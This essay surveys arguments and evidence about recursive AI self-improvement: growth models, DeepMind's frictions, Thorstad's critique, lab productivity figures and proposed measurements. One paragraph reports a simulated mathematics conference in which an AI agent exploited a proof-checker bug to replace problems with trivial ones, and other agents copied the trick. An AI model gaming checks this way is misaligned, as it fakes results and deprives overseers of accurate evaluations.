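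The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better software adds to research. It makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and it reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. In its model, the weaker effect sets the pace of research. If AI researchers became a hundred times cheaper but people still had to decide which results to trust, the lower cost would soon stop speeding up research.

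Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once the time between generations of AI could fall no further. Training a leading model can take three months or more. With a new generation every three months, software that doubled in quality each time would improve 16-fold in a year. That growth would be extremely fast, but its rate would stay constant unless the generations got shorter or the gain from each got larger. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a finished model with further training, though it is unclear how far that can go.

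### DeepMind's routes and frictions

Developing superintelligence might not require AI systems to improve themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate together: larger models with more compute and data; new methods that replace or extend today's; large groups of AGI systems working together; and recursive self-improvement. Human researchers could direct the first three throughout. Self-improvement could speed up the others, which is why forecasts of a rapid transition usually rely on it.

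They also list seven frictions, each with something that might offset it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of data | Models need more good text than people write | Simulations, practice and data that models produce |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing so fast | Income from AI, and more efficient models |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods may never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
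| Harder research | Each discovery takes more effort than the last | Many more artificial researchers |
| Borrowed concepts | Models trained on human writing may be unable to form new concepts | Groups of models, or learning from direct experience |
| Poor evaluation | Testers can't measure general ability above human level quickly | AI that writes tests and helps people to judge answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

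Genewein and colleagues are least worried about research getting harder over time. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. But this comparison covers only the researchers' thinking, and they would still have to wait for experiments.

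One thought experiment about AI's reliance on borrowed concepts involves a modern model that has learned only from science written before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. The same is true of anyone alive at the time, and people developed the theory only after generations of measurement, so the example is better evidence for the importance of experiments than for a special weakness in AI.

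Evaluation looks like the most serious obstacle to self-improvement. A system that chooses its own changes has to know which changes are improvements, and a faulty test will lead it to choose the wrong ones. In one simulated mathematics conference, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the rest. A research cycle without people would need a way to act on such objections.

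Some deliberate slowdown has already occurred. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The philosophical case against an explosion

Thorstad makes a broader attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent idea. What he disputes is the growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt:

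- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can slow everything. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.
- Growth uses up energy, materials and money, and the laws of physics limit how small and fast chips can be.
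- Exponentially more computing has brought at best steady, linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

He also warns against extrapolating from past growth. World population had been growing ever faster, and in 1960 a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. An r of 1.2 means that discoveries get harder but the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar point about the economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, arguing that even if returns to research are lower than existing estimates, that is not enough to rule out explosive growth. Thorstad knows that his opponents build diminishing returns into their models.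 He replies that even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement, and no historical data cover that many rounds.

The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are one of Thorstad's examples, but every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The relevant scale here is how much AI research a system can do, and a critic has to show that gains are slow on that scale.

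The bottleneck argument is the hardest to answer, and Chan and colleagues concede much of it when they call the evidence on compute mixed. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson partly avoid it by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, takes the similar position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could still quickly change models' abilities in ways that matter for safety. For example, a tenfold speed-up that stopped after two years would refute Bostrom's curve but would still give regulators reason for concern.

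A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's work objected that copies of one AI researcher are identical, while each person a company hires brings new ideas and training. One of the two replied that a company has to accept less able people as it hires more, whereas every copy of a first-rate researcher is first-rate, and copies can learn different things. The reader answered that a company staffed only by copies would have one set of blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both effects are probably real, but nobody has yet measured their relative size, which determines how much research effort more copies add.

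### What the laboratories report

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's account of its own work, which *RSI Is the New AGI* credits with making the phrase "recursive self-improvement" popular. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Code output per engineer was about eight times higher than in 2024. These are poor measures of progress, because a longer program isn't necessarily better and writing code is only one step in research.

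Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so outsiders can't easily check the figure, and humans still supervised the work. In a separate comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous year's models. The advantage is modest, but it is in judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.

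In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The claim is therefore about capable assistance, not research without people. GPT-6 also still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

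OpenAI's researchers find AI assistance valuable. A company chart reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. However, spending reflects how much researchers use AI, and it can rise much faster than their output.

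Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Staff at Anthropic reported working about four times as fast with Mythos Preview, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A trial with early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Tools have improved since then, but the trial measured speed, while the other figures are self-reported. Together, these figures are good evidence that AI provides large and growing assistance. None of them shows a cycle that would keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding staff and chips.

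### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This could happen before AI does all the research, and fully automating research would not guarantee it.

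Their calculation follows a small improvement through one cycle. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that rise adds about 1% to research effort. They roughly estimate that r is 1, meaning that 1% more research effort makes the algorithms another 1% more efficient. A productivity gain of 15% per point is therefore the threshold at which the cycle just sustains itself.

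To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported were correct, each point would have added about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At 15% a point, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

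Both numbers could easily be wrong. At r = 1.9, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8%, so 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. Two of them call the calculation "very loose" in the METR note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

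Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI might speed up work that computers can check, such as making code run faster, but do little for other work. If training a model consisted of two steps that cost the same, making one almost free would only about halve the total cost, and progress would slow again until AI could improve the other step. They call this temporary speed-up a growth spurt. It could produce a system that is superhuman at optimising software but still far from generally superhuman.

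Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a chance of about 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast was about automation, which might come without faster growth in effective compute.

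### Measurements that would tell assistance from a cycle

Researchers need to know whether progress speeds up after accounting for growth in staff and chips. Both have roughly tripled annually at the leading companies in recent years, so that growth alone could explain faster progress. If algorithmic efficiency grew faster with each generation of models while a company's staff and chips stayed about the same, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining cycle. One fast generation would not be enough, because a temporary spurt would look the same at first.

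Companies could already measure several of the quantities involved. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024 and how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also suggest that a company randomly assign models of different ability to its teams and compare the results, which would replace the survey answers behind the 9% figure.

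One inexpensive way to test whether experiments limit AI progress would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose doubling both would double the speed of progress. If doubling the researchers alone would barely speed up progress, experiments are the constraint, and millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. If it would give half the gain of doubling both, more thinking can largely replace experiments.

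Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues observe that current reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors.
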